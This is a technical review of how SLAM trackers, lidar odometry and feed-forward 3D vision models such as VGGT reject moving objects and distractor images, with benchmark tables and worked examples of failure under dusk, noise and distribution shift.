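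The new system's error stays between 0.2 and 1.1 cm on all five Wild-SLAM sequences.

### Why filtering by error size is not enough

The patch tracker inside the new system already discards points with large reprojection errors, meaning points that land far from where the current pose and depth predict. If that filter caught every moving point, the mask would add nothing. Zhong and colleagues tested this by switching parts of the system off, with these average errors in centimetres:

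| Motion mask | Depth prior | Bonn | Wild-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 4.82 | 1.23 |
| off | on, adaptive weight | 3.91 | 3.78 |
| on | off | 2.67 | 0.98 |
| on | on, fixed weight | 2.52 | 0.82 |
| on | on, adaptive weight | 2.20 | 0.42 |

The adaptive weight gives the predicted depths more influence when the tracker's own depths are uncertain, for example when the camera barely changes position. Removing only the mask from the full system raises the error from 2.20 to 3.91 cm on Bonn and from 0.42 to 3.78 cm on Wild-SLAM, so the filter lets harmful points through.

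*FLoTS-SLAM* uses geometry to explain how moving objects can escape error-based filtering. For a given camera motion, a static point of unknown depth can reappear only along one line in the next image, the *epipolar line*. If an object moves along that line, the solver can fit the movement by giving the object's points a wrong depth, which leaves no large error to filter. If the object moves across the line, the solver can reduce the error by shifting the estimated camera pose, and all the object's points shift it in the same direction.

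The ninefold rise on Wild-SLAM still overstates the filter's weakness. With the depth prior off, the mask only lowers the error from 1.23 to 0.98 cm. Most of the rise comes from using the depth prior without a mask. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to uncertain patches on moving objects staying in the optimisation. The epipolar geometry also suggests that once the prior ties a point to a plausible depth, the solver can no longer account for the object's motion by changing that depth, so more of the motion may end up in the camera pose.

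The plain patch tracker, with no mask and no prior, had an average error of 1.23 cm over five sequences, so its error on any one of them was at most about 6 cm. It therefore did far better on the moving tables than DROID-SLAM. The two trackers differ in too many ways to attribute this to the filter, but filtering by error size evidently doesn't always fail. The evidence for the mask is stronger on Bonn, where it cuts the plain tracker's error by 45 per cent.

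The mask can help even if it isn't very accurate. On DAVIS, a standard set of videos for testing how well programs outline moving objects, the area shared by the predicted and true regions averaged about 70 per cent of their combined area. In about a fifth of the frames, it was no more than half. A patch tracker needs only a sample of the static pixels, so it can tolerate some of them being wrongly marked as moving, but it can still pick bad patches from a moving object that the mask misses.

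### Learning what moves before or during the run

MegaSaM and WildGS-SLAM also mark moving regions without a list of object classes. MegaSaM adds a network to DROID-SLAM that predicts the probability that each pixel is moving. Like the mask of Zhong and colleagues, this network was trained in advance. MegaSaM is designed to process a whole recording after it has been made, but long recordings did not fit into the 16 GB of graphics memory available for the test. The figures in the table therefore come from a version that cuts each recording into segments and joins the results. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to MegaSaM and may be why it does worse than plain DROID-SLAM on the sequence with the moving person.

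WildGS-SLAM builds a Gaussian-splatting map of the static scene and compares each new image with a view rendered from the map. During the run, it trains a small network to predict from DINOv2 features where the two will disagree, and it gives those pixels less weight in tracking. NeRF On-the-go also uses such a network, but it starts with known camera poses, which WildGS-SLAM has to estimate.

WildGS-SLAM needs many overlapping views before its small network is reliable. A camera that moves around one room for a thousand frames provides them, and WildGS-SLAM comes close to the new system on Bonn and Wild-SLAM. On Sintel, the camera moves fast and each recording has at most 50 frames. WildGS-SLAM's error there is 18.2 cm, slightly worse than the 17.5 cm of DROID-SLAM, which has no special handling for moving objects. The new system's error is 1.9 cm because its mask network was trained beforehand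 on about 400,000 images with known moving regions. BA-Track, which also learned in advance to separate the camera's motion from that of individual points, does well on Sintel too, with an error of 3.4 cm.

Learning during the run can also reduce accuracy when little in the scene moves. Li and colleagues found that WildGS-SLAM was noticeably less accurate than DROID-SLAM on two low-motion sequences from TUM, another indoor dataset. They attribute this to visually complex rooms that are hard to map. A poor map doesn't match the images even at static pixels, so the system gives less weight to good measurements.

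A mask trained in advance may fail on scenes unlike its training data. Zhong and colleagues trained theirs on three synthetic datasets and one of indoor scenes, and none of their tracking tests uses real outdoor video.

### Adding traffic in steps

Comparing different recordings can't isolate the effect of moving objects, because the rooms and camera paths differ too. *VIODE* (2021) addresses this by simulating a drone that carries a stereo camera and an inertial sensor. The drone flies through three environments, each with four levels of traffic, from no moving vehicles to many.

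*A Visual-Inertial Motion Prior SLAM for Dynamic Environments* (Sun, Zhang and Wei, 2025) tests five versions of classical visual-inertial tracking on two of these environments. The trackers aren't learned, but the test compares different ways of handling traffic. The paper gives no unit for ATE, although other work on VIODE uses metres.

| System | City, no traffic | City, heavy traffic | Car park, no traffic | Car park, heavy traffic |
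|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINS-Fusion | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.166 |
| VINS-Fusion with RANSAC | 0.318 | 0.301 | 0.099 | 0.310 |
| VINS-Fusion with vehicle masks | 0.158 | 0.247 | 0.108 | 0.140 |
| DynaVINS | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| IDY-VINS | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.092 | 0.088 |

VINS-Fusion, which has no special defence against moving objects, gets worse by a third in the city and by 60 per cent in the car park. With RANSAC, it does even worse in heavy traffic, and in the car park it diverged with a medium number of vehicles. Sun and colleagues say that RANSAC wrongly removes static features when moving objects are large. That fits the car park results, where RANSAC works well with little or no traffic, but it can't explain the city results, where the error is just as high without any traffic.

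The vehicle masks come with the dataset, so detection errors barely affect the results. Masking still increases the tracker's error in the heaviest city traffic, from 0.211 to 0.247. Vehicles cover much of the view in that sequence, and Sun and colleagues suggest that features on slow vehicles were still useful. Even a mask that correctly identifies every moving vehicle can leave the tracker with too little else to track.

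DynaVINS and Sun and colleagues' own IDY-VINS use the inertial sensor to predict how the camera moved, and discount features that don't fit the prediction. Their errors barely rise as traffic increases, and sometimes fall. This supports the earlier argument that a second sensor can be used to identify which of two consistent motions is the camera's when counting features can't. The choice is probably easier in the simulation than on a real street.

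### Lidar among moving objects

Lidar odometry faces the same problem when it aligns each scan with a map. Chen, Le Gentil and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Static Assumption*, propose a geometric test for motion that treats time as a fourth coordinate. It takes about two seconds of recent scans and fits a flat surface to each small neighbourhood of points in space and time. If (a, b, c) is the spatial part of the surface's normal (the direction at right angles to it) and (v₁, v₂, v₃) is the surface's velocity, the time part is

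d = −(a·v₁ + b·v₂ + c·v₃)

A wall has d = 0, but the front of an approaching bus doesn't. The program drops points where d is too far from zero, estimates the pose from the rest, and repeats both steps with the improved pose. By this formula, the flat side of a bus driving straight ahead also has d = 0, so the program keeps those points. That should do little harm, because the alignment step only measures distances at right angles to each surface, and the side of the bus has not moved in that direction.

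Chen and colleagues recorded three sequences in which moving objects dominate the view, on routes of 266 to 393 metres. FAST-LIO2, which assumes a static world, had errors of 12 to 28 metres. iG-LIO, which makes the same assumption, was the most accurate method on the easiest sequence, at 0.74 metres, but diverged on the other two. Chen and colleagues' method had errors of 0.8 to 3.0 metres. TRLO, which removes objects found by a learned detector, did about equally well, at 0.8 to 2.8 metres.

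On routes with many buildings and other fixed structures, the methods designed for moving objects had no clear advantage. On two city routes of about 2 kilometres, TRLO had errors of 8.8 and 12.0 metres, against 2.0 and 4.1 for FAST-LIO2, though the two systems differ in more than the detector. Chen and colleagues conclude that tests on city driving data understate the problem, because measurements from static surfaces outweigh those from traffic there.

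Tests on their own method confirm that the surroundings matter. Removing the motion test raised the method's error only from 0.64 to 0.79 metres on a route rich in structure, but from 0.79 to 6.14 metres on one of the routes dominated by moving objects, and from 0.46 to 35.84 metres on a route with moving objects and few distinct structures.

### Estimating the objects' motion as well

All of these systems try to ignore moving objects. Morris, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DynoSAM*, instead keep the features on each moving object and add its motion to the list of unknowns. Every point m on a rigid object obeys the same equation from one frame to the next,

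mₖ = H·mₖ₋₁

where H is a rigid motion seen from a fixed point in the world. The solver estimates the camera path, the static map, the points on each object and one H per object and frame together. Features on a bus then no longer compete with those on the street. An earlier stage still has to decide which features belong to which object, so this doesn't remove the circular problem of the first section.

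The version of DynoSAM that estimates motions directly had an average error of 0.05 to 0.40 metres in an object's movement between frames, depending on the sequence, across nine sequences of the driving dataset KITTI. KITTI's cameras record ten frames per second, so an error of 0.1 metres per frame means an error of 1 metre per second in the object's speed.

Estimates of the camera's path can become less accurate when objects hide the static scene. On six VIODE sequences with medium or heavy traffic, DynoSAM had an absolute trajectory error (ATE) of between 0.76 and 2.56 metres, compared with 0.06 to 0.19 metres for DynaVINS. DynoSAM was usually more accurate from one frame to the next. Morris and colleagues attribute most of DynoSAM's ATE to moments when vehicles start to block the view completely. At those moments, DynaVINS uses its inertial sensor to reject the vehicles' features. DynoSAM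 also has no loop closure to correct the path later. It used an inertial sensor too, and without it diverged on four of the six sequences.

An error in the camera's path can also cause errors in the estimated object positions. *CAOS-SLAM* (2026) uses the camera pose to estimate object positions, and checks both against motion capture. The two sequences with the largest camera errors also have some of the largest object errors. Estimating object motion therefore adds useful information but doesn't replace a reliable camera track.

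### Newer results and their limits

Systems published in 2026 have improved these scores only slightly. On Bonn, the average error of Zhong and colleagues' system is 55 per cent lower than DROID-SLAM's, and *FLoTS-SLAM*, which builds on DROID-SLAM, reports a reduction of 59 per cent. It first estimates the poses from the pixels most likely to be static, with all depths held fixed. It then replaces the observed positions of the most suspect pixels with the positions they would have if they were static, and refines poses and depths together. This stops a moving object from distorting the depths as well as the pose.

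The system's test for motion still relies on enough of the scene being static. It treats large differences between observed and predicted image motion as signs of moving objects only once the median difference is small, which it takes to mean that the frames are well aligned. But the median is also small when the estimated camera pose fits the motion of an object that fills most of the image.

On Wild-SLAM, *SCOUT-SLAM* reports an average error of 0.47 cm, practically the same as the 0.46 cm it reports for WildGS-SLAM. It does slightly worse on the two table sequences, probably because a foreground object moves slowly near the edge of the image. Differences of a millimetre or two don't show which system would work better in a street. Li and colleagues call the indoor benchmarks saturated, so they recorded seven outdoor sequences in city centres to replace them.

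Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of one of the competing systems, so none is independent, and different papers can report quite different scores for the same system. For DynaVINS in the busiest VIODE car park, Morris and colleagues report an error of 0.065 metres, while Sun and colleagues report 0.124 metres. WildGS-SLAM's average error on Wild-SLAM is 0.66 cm in one paper and 0.46 cm in another, though the two may have used different sequences. These differences are about as large as the gaps between the leading systems, but far too small to explain DROID-SLAM's failure on the moving tables.

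The recordings are also short. At 30 frames per second, 2,000 frames last just over a minute, so the tests provide little evidence about errors that build up over an hour of driving.

Speed limits which of these systems a robot could use today. The new system processes only 2 frames per second on a powerful graphics card, because it runs its feed-forward model on several images for every frame. A car at 15 metres per second would travel 7.5 metres between updates. Li and colleagues' system is about five times as fast. DynoSAM takes about 16 seconds on average to optimise a window of 20 frames, plus about a quarter of a second per object in each frame to refine the object's motion. Chen and colleagues' lidar method is fast enough, because it processes a scan in about 50 milliseconds and a new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds.

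## Do large feed-forward 3D models reject outliers without being told to?

A *feed-forward 3D model* is a network that outputs camera poses and scene geometry directly from a set of images, without iterative optimization. The trackers in the last section still used a solver to compute the camera's path, even when a feed-forward model supplied the masks and depths. A feed-forward model on its own has no solver to compute residuals or apply an inlier threshold, so any outlier rejection has to happen inside the network.

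### From images to poses without an outlier test

The best-known model of this kind is VGGT, which has about 1.2 billion parameters. As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VGGT*, describe it, the model works in three stages:

1. A pretrained network divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a *token*, a list of numbers that describes it. VGGT adds a camera token and four spare tokens to each image.
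2. The tokens pass through 24 layers of attention within each image, which alternate with 24 layers of attention across all the images.
3. One small network reads the camera tokens and outputs each camera's pose and field of view. Another reads the patch tokens and outputs a depth, a 3D point and a confidence for every pixel.

Attention updates a token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. If sⱼ is a learned score for how well token j matches, its weight is

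wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

These weights resemble those of a robust loss, but they depend on learned matches instead of residuals, and they never reach zero. Suppose a patch of wall has one good match, with a score of 3, in each of 30 relevant images, and one poor match, with a score of 0, in each irrelevant image. Ten irrelevant images together receive about 2 per cent of the weight, and fifty receive about 8 per cent.

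The predicted confidence isn't an outlier test either. In simplified form, training minimises C·|e| − α·log C for each pixel, where e is the depth error, C the confidence and α a constant. This loss is lowest when C = α/|e|, so the network learns to predict high confidence where its training errors were small. After training, it has no true depth to compare with, so it can't detect when a confident prediction is wrong.

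Pi3 has a similar design to VGGT. *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) lists the main differences, which include 18 pairs of attention layers instead of 24 and simpler output networks. Pi3 also has no reference image, whereas VGGT uses the first image as a reference, gives it its own special tokens, and expresses all geometry in that camera's coordinates.

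### Whole images from other scenes

*Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses entire images as distractors. On three of its four datasets, each test mixes 30 images of one scene with 10, 30 or 50 from other scenes. The fourth, ETH3D, has smaller scenes, so its tests use 14 clean images and 5, 14 or 30 distractors. The results are averages over ten random draws.

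VGGT's camera error rises with the number of distractors (irrelevant images) in its input. But its internal features separate distractors from images of the right scene, even though it was not trained to detect them. In the early layers, images of the right scene are hardly more similar to a chosen *anchor* image than distractors are. This gap grows with depth and is widest in the last layer.

Han and colleagues turn this into a filter. They scale every feature vector F in the last layer to length 1 and score image j against the anchor i by

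r = average of Fᵢ(u)·Fⱼ(v) over all pairs of positions u and v

The filter keeps images that score at least 0.65 and runs VGGT again on only those. The table compares the resulting absolute trajectory error (ATE) with that of MASt3R-SfM, which matches images and then optimises the whole reconstruction. Each pair of figures shows the error with the fewest and the most distractors.

| Dataset | VGGT | VGGT with filter | MASt3R-SfM |
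|---|---|---|---|
| Phototourism | 0.307 to 0.383 | 0.264 to 0.266 | 1.356 to 1.233 |
| On-the-go | 0.079 to 0.156 | 0.052 to 0.066 | 0.075 to 0.077 |
| RobustNeRF | 0.152 to 0.168 | 0.139 to 0.137 | 0.115 to 0.118 |
| ETH3D | 0.857 to 1.017 | 0.622 to 0.864 | 2.387 to 2.380 |

On Phototourism, a set of internet photographs of landmarks, the extra distractors raise VGGT's error by a quarter but barely change the error of the filtered version. So VGGT does not reject the distractors by itself. Its last layer distinguishes them from the other images, but only after earlier layers have mixed information from all the images, which may be why a second run helps.

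MASt3R-SfM is much less accurate on two of the datasets, but its error barely changes with the number of distractors on any of them. It has the lowest ATE of the three on the RobustNeRF scenes. Han and colleagues attribute this to the scenes being small and their images overlapping heavily, which suits global optimization. The filtered VGGT still has smaller rotation errors between consecutive images on these scenes, about 1.2 degrees compared with 2.7 for MASt3R-SfM.

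Distractors also mostly degrade the poses. On ETH3D, the relative depth error of plain VGGT falls slightly, from 4.3 to 4.0 per cent, as the number of distractors rises. Filtering lowers it to about 3 per cent.

Han and colleagues use the same threshold for all four datasets, but they chose it using two of them, Phototourism and On-the-go. It was the highest of the four values they tried, so a higher one might work better. A second version of the filter scores images by the attention they receive from the anchor, with a threshold of 0.05, and performs about as well.

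The next table shows the average percentage of distractors that the feature rule rejects for VGGT and Pi3. MegaLoc is a separate network for recognising places.

| Dataset | VGGT | Pi3 | MegaLoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phototourism | 84 | 43 | 52 |
| On-the-go | 94 | 80 | 43 |
| RobustNeRF | 59 | 53 | 10 |
| ETH3D | 99 | 73 | 30 |

These rates count only distractors, so a filter that also rejected clean images would score just as well. The comparison also puts MegaLoc at a disadvantage because it needs a suitable cut-off for each dataset. When Han and colleagues set the cut-off using the true number of clean images, MegaLoc rejected between 65 and 92 per cent of distractors.

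Pi3 has a lower rejection rate than VGGT on every dataset, and it depends more on the filter. On Phototourism, its ATE is better than VGGT's with 10 distractors (0.251) but much worse with 50 (0.574). With 50, the feature rule rejects fewer than 30 per cent of the distractors and reduces the error only to 0.461, while the attention rule reduces it to 0.317. The gap between clean and irrelevant images is also smaller in Pi3's features than in VGGT's. Han and colleagues don't establish why, but VGGT's reference image may help by giving the network a fixed scene to compare the other images with.

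### Moving objects inside otherwise good images

The feature score averages products of features over all pairs of positions, which gives the same number as multiplying the average feature of one image by the average feature of the other. The score therefore doesn't measure whether any particular point matches. A pedestrian who covers a twentieth of an image hardly changes its average, so the filter keeps the whole image, including the pedestrian. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method filters only whole views.

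*Visual Geometry Transformer in the Wild* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks at distractors of this smaller kind. It finds that in VGGT and Pi3, a point chosen on the static part of a scene gives high attention weights to patches on the distractor. The models also assign high confidence to the distractor's points, so deleting low-confidence points does not remove them.

They then repeat the run, using masks of the true distractor regions to set those regions' attention scores to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the distractors get no weight. The confidence predicted for them drops sharply and the false points disappear, without any change to the network's parameters. This is good evidence that the distractors contaminate the output through attention, though it consists of example images without error figures. In practice, a user would not normally have the masks.

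Pan and colleagues therefore train the models to produce a similar effect. They adjust the attention layers with a small set of added parameters and use two losses. Both depend on S, the cosine similarity between a patch's features and those of its closest match in another image:

- The *suppression loss*, max(0, S − 0.1), applies to distractor patches. A patch on a moving toy with a similarity of 0.7 to its closest match adds 0.6, and training lowers this by making the features less alike.
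- The *consistency loss*, S·max(0, γ − S), applies to static patches and pulls matching ones together until their similarity reaches a margin γ. The factor S reduces the pull on doubtful matches.

They also add a *mask head*, a small network that predicts which pixels belong to distractors so that the program can delete the corresponding 3D points. Training it requires masks but no 3D measurements. People identified the distractors in about 1,000 images from the RobustNeRF scenes, and a segmentation tool outlined them. More masks came from an existing outdoor dataset.

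The tests use ten images per scene. Each pair in the table gives the distance from the predicted points to the reference geometry, then the distance from the reference to the predicted points. The second distance grows when parts of the scene are missing from the prediction.

| Model | On-the-go | RobustNeRF |
|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R (an older pairwise model) | 0.037 / 0.080 | 0.031 / 0.068 |
| VGGT | 0.041 / 0.146 | 0.021 / 0.045 |
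| VGGT with the new training | 0.033 / 0.117 | 0.011 / 0.025 |
| Pi3 | 0.051 / 0.074 | 0.017 / 0.016 |
| Pi3 with the new training | 0.027 / 0.060 | 0.010 / 0.010 |

The training improves every average in the table. The RobustNeRF results are weaker evidence, because the training masks came from the same scenes. On-the-go was new to the models, and VGGT improves less on it. Neither dataset has measured geometry, so Pan and colleagues made the reference by running Pi3 on distractor-free images. A low error therefore means that a model agrees with Pi3's output on those images, including any mistakes in that output.

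Combining the parts does not always reduce the error. In the On-the-go scenes with the most occlusion, the suppression loss alone cuts VGGT's average error from 0.147 to 0.101. Adding the consistency loss raises it to 0.148, and then adding the mask head lowers it to 0.126. On one annotated scene, the mask head finds 57 per cent of the distractor pixels, and 63 per cent of the pixels it marks are correct. When a tenth of the training masks wrongly label distractors as static, it finds only 34 per cent of the distractor pixels.

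The new training demonstrably improves the point cloud but hardly changes the camera poses. The largest improvement in ATE on any On-the-go scene is about 2 per cent, and on one scene the error rises slightly. The pose test itself may also be flawed. Pan and colleagues list rotation errors of 50 to 122, presumably in degrees, for VGGT with and without the new training, while Han and colleagues found errors of 1 to 2 degrees for VGGT on the same dataset.

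### Why the two findings are compatible

Both papers find that distractors contaminate the output of an unmodified model. Han and colleagues observe that attention to distractor images rises in the second-to-last layer and falls again in the last. The papers differ in how well the distractor can be matched.

A patch from an unrelated photograph has no true counterpart in the scene being reconstructed, so its matches are weak and scattered, like the 60 random mismatches in the bus example. The photograph's average feature also differs from those of the scene's images. A moving toy or bus looks the same in every image that contains it, so its patches match strongly, and attention based on visual similarity will find them. If the object is rigid, the matches are also consistent with a single motion.

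This explanation fits the evidence, but neither paper tests it. Many of the distractors in Pan and colleagues' data appear in only a few images or change from one image to the next, so consistency across views can't explain all the leakage. A controlled test would keep an object's size fixed and vary the number of images it appears in.

### Pairwise models adapted to motion

DUSt3R, the older model in the last table, takes two images and predicts a 3D point for every pixel in both, in the first camera's coordinates. The camera poses are then computed from these points, which works only if the points are static. MonST3R extends DUSt3R to scenes with motion. It uses optical flow to model the movement and leaves out moving pixels when it computes the camera poses.

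Easi3R needs no further training. It combines the attention maps between pairs of images to find regions that violate the geometry of a static scene, then reduces attention to them. Pan and colleagues report that this works when the viewpoint changes little, but that when it changes a lot, static regions also correlate poorly between the two images and Easi3R discards them too. They also find that MonST3R, which was designed for video, leaves distractors in the result and misaligns static surfaces on the unordered photographs of On-the-go. This criticism comes from a competitor and rests on a few examples.

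Processing images in pairs is also slow. MonST3R takes about 15 seconds for 5 images and 71 seconds for 20, not counting the optical flow, while VGGT processes 20 images together in 1.4 seconds.

### Models trained on moving scenes

Newer models are trained on far more motion. VGGT-Ω (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) outputs only depths and camera parameters, not motion masks. Its largest version has 10 billion parameters, and its labelled training data cover about 4 million scenes and sequences.

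Preparing those data still involves explicit outlier rejection. To label ordinary videos with camera poses, the team detects people, cars and other movable objects, discards all matches on them, and runs RANSAC and bundle adjustment on the rest. It also discards any sequence that looks doubtful. The network then trains on the full images, including the moving objects, with the resulting camera poses. It can therefore learn from examples to infer the camera's motion from the street rather than from a moving bus.

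The table shows how accurately several models estimate the relative poses of ten images drawn at random from each sequence. The score, from 0 to 100, summarises how many image pairs have errors below each angle up to 3 degrees. Sintel and TUM-Dynamic contain moving people or objects, and the other two datasets show only static scenes.

| Model | Sintel | TUM-Dynamic | ETH3D | 7 Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
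| MonST3R | 4.3 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| MegaSaM | 22.5 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| VGGT | 15.0 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 10.9 |
| Pi3 | 14.8 | 16.1 | 35.3 | 13.3 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 46.1 | 18.7 |
| VGGT-Ω (10 billion) | 40.0 | 36.4 | 56.3 | 36.4 |

Training on moving scenes isn't enough by itself. Pi3 and Depth Anything 3 were also trained on such scenes, yet on Sintel they do about as well as VGGT and worse than MegaSaM, which optimises its output. VGGT-Ω does much better than all four, but it also roughly triples VGGT's score on static scenes, so its larger size and extra data of every kind may explain as much of the gain as the moving scenes do.

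There is some sign that the network learns to separate moving things from static ones. When the team grouped its internal features by similarity, one group followed a moving dancer and left out the static crowd behind her, even though the model had been given neither motion labels nor the order of the frames. The separation was cleanest in an early layer. In the deepest layers, the same procedure picked out everyone in the picture, moving or not. This is a single example, but it suggests that a filter for moving objects should not use the last layer just because Han and colleagues did.

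These models can also fail on repetitive scenery. In a video from a ski lift above a uniform snowfield, VGGT-Ω recovers the camera's path, but Depth Anything 3 estimates almost no camera motion, presumably because the patches of snow look alike.

Other teams add parts that handle motion explicitly. *StreetForward* (2026) builds on the observation that VGGT's attention favours static structure, and adds a network that predicts each pixel's velocity in street scenes. *DynamicVGGT* (2026) adds motion tokens and attention over time for driving. According to *PhyVGGT* (2026), the original attention design blurs the edges of moving parts and pulls their depth towards its value in other frames, so it underestimates movement towards or away from the camera, which is the direction that matters most for a car when the vehicle ahead brakes.

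### Testing the output instead of the network

An explicit outlier test can also come after the prediction. Some feed-forward models output a Gaussian-splatting scene, made of soft coloured blobs that each belong to the image that produced them. A pedestrian who appears in one photograph becomes a set of blobs belonging to that photograph. Comparing the photograph with a rendering from the same camera does not expose the pedestrian as an outlier, because those blobs reproduce the pedestrian.

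Seo and Heo (2026), in *Per-View Gaussian Predictions Enable Training-Free Distractor Filtering in Feed-Forward 3DGS*, avoid this with a leave-one-out test:

1. Remove all the blobs that belong to one image, and render the scene from that image's camera using the rest.
2. Compare the rendering with the photograph using pretrained image features. Mark regions that differ, provided the other images cover them and removing the blobs revealed a surface further away.
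3. Temporarily delete the blobs behind each marked region and render the scene from three other cameras. Accept the deletion only if the renderings get closer to those cameras' photographs. Regions with a milder difference have to pass further checks.

The method improved image quality for all three models in the main tests, on RobustNeRF and On-the-go with 4, 8 and 16 images. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 decibels. Skipping the third step and deleting every marked region achieves only about half of the average gain. The third step also protects clean scenes, where quality fell by no more than 0.07 decibels, but it accounts for most of the running time. With 16 images, one model predicts the scene in 0.3 seconds and the filter then takes about 18 seconds.

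The main tests use the true camera poses, so they don't show whether the filter could repair a reconstruction when distractors have already caused errors in the poses. Seo and Heo still found gains of 0.3 to 0.9 decibels with a model that estimates its own poses, but the filter does not correct those poses.

### A majority that agrees

None of these studies tests outliers that agree with each other and outnumber the inliers, the case that defeats classical estimators. In Han and colleagues' hardest setting, 50 distractors outnumber 30 clean images, but the distractors come from several scenes. If they come from the other five Phototourism landmarks in the test, each landmark contributes about ten images, and the 30 clean images are still the largest consistent group. The dynamic benchmarks include large moving objects, but the published scores don't separate out the images in which such objects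 fill most of the view.

Seo and Heo assume that a distractor appears in only some of the images. If a van stands in the same place in 12 of 16 photographs, their filter does not remove it. When the blobs from one of those 12 photographs are removed, the van remains in the rendering, so the filter marks nothing. The 4 photographs without the van do differ from their renderings, but the filter marks nothing there either, because removing their blobs leaves the van's blobs in front of the wall and reveals no surface further away.

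When the outliers are whole images, the anchor might help even if they are the majority. Suppose a user has 30 photographs of one church and 50 of another. Picking an anchor from the first group specifies which church to reconstruct, and the feature rule compares every image with that anchor, regardless of which group is larger. This would be easy to test, but the test would not settle the case of the bus, because every frame contains both the bus and the street, and choosing a different anchor doesn't separate them.

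## What happens to outlier rejection when conditions change, and can a model adapt?

A robust estimator has settings, such as an inlier threshold of 2 pixels, that suit particular conditions. The networks that supply its measurements and masks were trained on data from particular places, seasons and times of day. Distribution shift can make both the settings and the networks' outputs wrong at the same time.

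### How much accuracy models lose

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them, without further training, on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. Their score, mAP50, combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over cars, buses, trucks and people. A detection is correct if its class is right and its box's overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. The table gives each detector's clear-weather score and the percentage of that score it lost.

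| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

Every detector lost at least half of its score at night, but the size of that loss depends heavily on a few vehicles. The score weights all four classes equally, so the 57 buses and 22 trucks in the night images determine half of it, while 2,000 cars determine a quarter. At night, the detectors lost 22 to 34 per cent of their score for cars and 35 to 49 per cent for people.

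The design also can't separate the effect of weather from the effect of changing datasets, although Mahin and colleagues present it as isolating the weather. ACDC supplied no clear-weather images for the test, so any difference in cameras, streets or labelling counts as an effect of the weather. The fog results may reflect this problem. Four of the five detectors scored almost as well in fog as in clear weather, and YOLOv8n scored higher on buses in fog (0.66) than in clear weather (0.54). The fog images contain only 23 buses, so chance may also explain the higher bus score.

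Localization can deteriorate even more sharply from one place to another. Soares, Abati and Semini (2025), in *VAR-SLAM*, ran the classical tracker ORB-SLAM3 on recordings from an office and a market. The tracker's absolute trajectory error was 7.5 cm in the nearly static office, but 3.2 and 3.6 metres in two market recordings. The market has moving people, carts and clutter, and its light and layout also differ from the office's, so the comparison can't establish which of these caused the larger error.

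Researchers corrupt clean data to isolate one cause. The practice goes back to ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of corruption at 5 levels of severity. KITTI-C applies 27 types to camera and lidar data from driving, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025). Sensor faults are also easy to simulate. The tests in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) black out cameras, remove lidar beams or narrow the lidar's field of view.

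Results from simulated weather are less certain because they depend on the programmer's assumptions about how weather affects a sensor. In the same tests, fog removes lidar points according to their distance, snow adds false points, and night changes only the camera images. The simulated fog can be checked against real data from the DENSE dataset, which covers over 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe and includes fog with visibility between 20 and 100 metres.

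### How dusk changes the majority

Suppose a camera tracks 140 features on a street and 60 on a nearby moving lorry, so the outlier rate is 30 per cent. At dusk, distant walls and kerbs lose contrast and the tracker finds only 40 features on them, but it still finds 60 on the lorry because it is close. The outlier rate is now 60 per cent, and a method that looks for the largest consistent group will return the lorry's motion.

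At dusk, there are too few inliers to satisfy the estimation contract for consensus maximisation. For a single unknown shift, the contract requires more than half of the features to be inliers. With 60 features on the lorry, the guarantee holds only while the street has at least 61, so the street can lose up to 79 of its 140 features.

A program that monitors how many features fit its answer would get little warning. If we ignore noise, the largest group contains 70 per cent of the features in clear air. Its share falls to 50 per cent when the two groups are equal, then rises to 60 per cent once the lorry's group is the larger one, which could easily look like a recovery.

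### How noise turns inliers into outliers

Poor light also makes feature positions less precise. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles from 1 to 2 pixels while the inlier threshold stays at 2 pixels, the estimator accepts 68 per cent of good measurements instead of 95. Of 140 street features, it accepts about 96 instead of 134.

This breaks a different condition of the contract, that the noise on each inlier never exceeds the threshold. Under the contract, a street feature that is 3 pixels off counts as an outlier, just like a feature on the lorry.

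As in the earlier fog example, noise on distant features can leave a nearby vehicle with the most features within the threshold. If dusk leaves 80 features on the street and doubles their noise but not the lorry's, about 55 street features fall within the threshold, compared with 57 of the lorry's. Neither the loss of street features nor the added noise would be enough alone.

Widening the threshold to 4 pixels brings the accepted share back to 95 per cent, but it doubles the contract's bound on the error from 4 to 8 pixels. It also accepts more features on slow-moving objects. Suppose the features on a van shift by 3 pixels more than the street does, with noise of 1 pixel. A threshold of 2 pixels around the street's true shift accepts about 16 per cent of them, and a threshold of 4 pixels accepts about 84 per cent.

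Darkness can also make it harder to meet the conditions on how inliers are spread. The features still visible at night may all lie in the light of the headlamps or around one shop window. Many errors in the camera pose affect neighbouring features in nearly the same way, so a small group of them may not reveal some of these errors, even when the group is a clear majority of the features.

### When the mask fails too

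A learned mask could solve the dusk example by removing the lorry, leaving only the 40 good features. But the network that produces the mask has to work in the same poor light.

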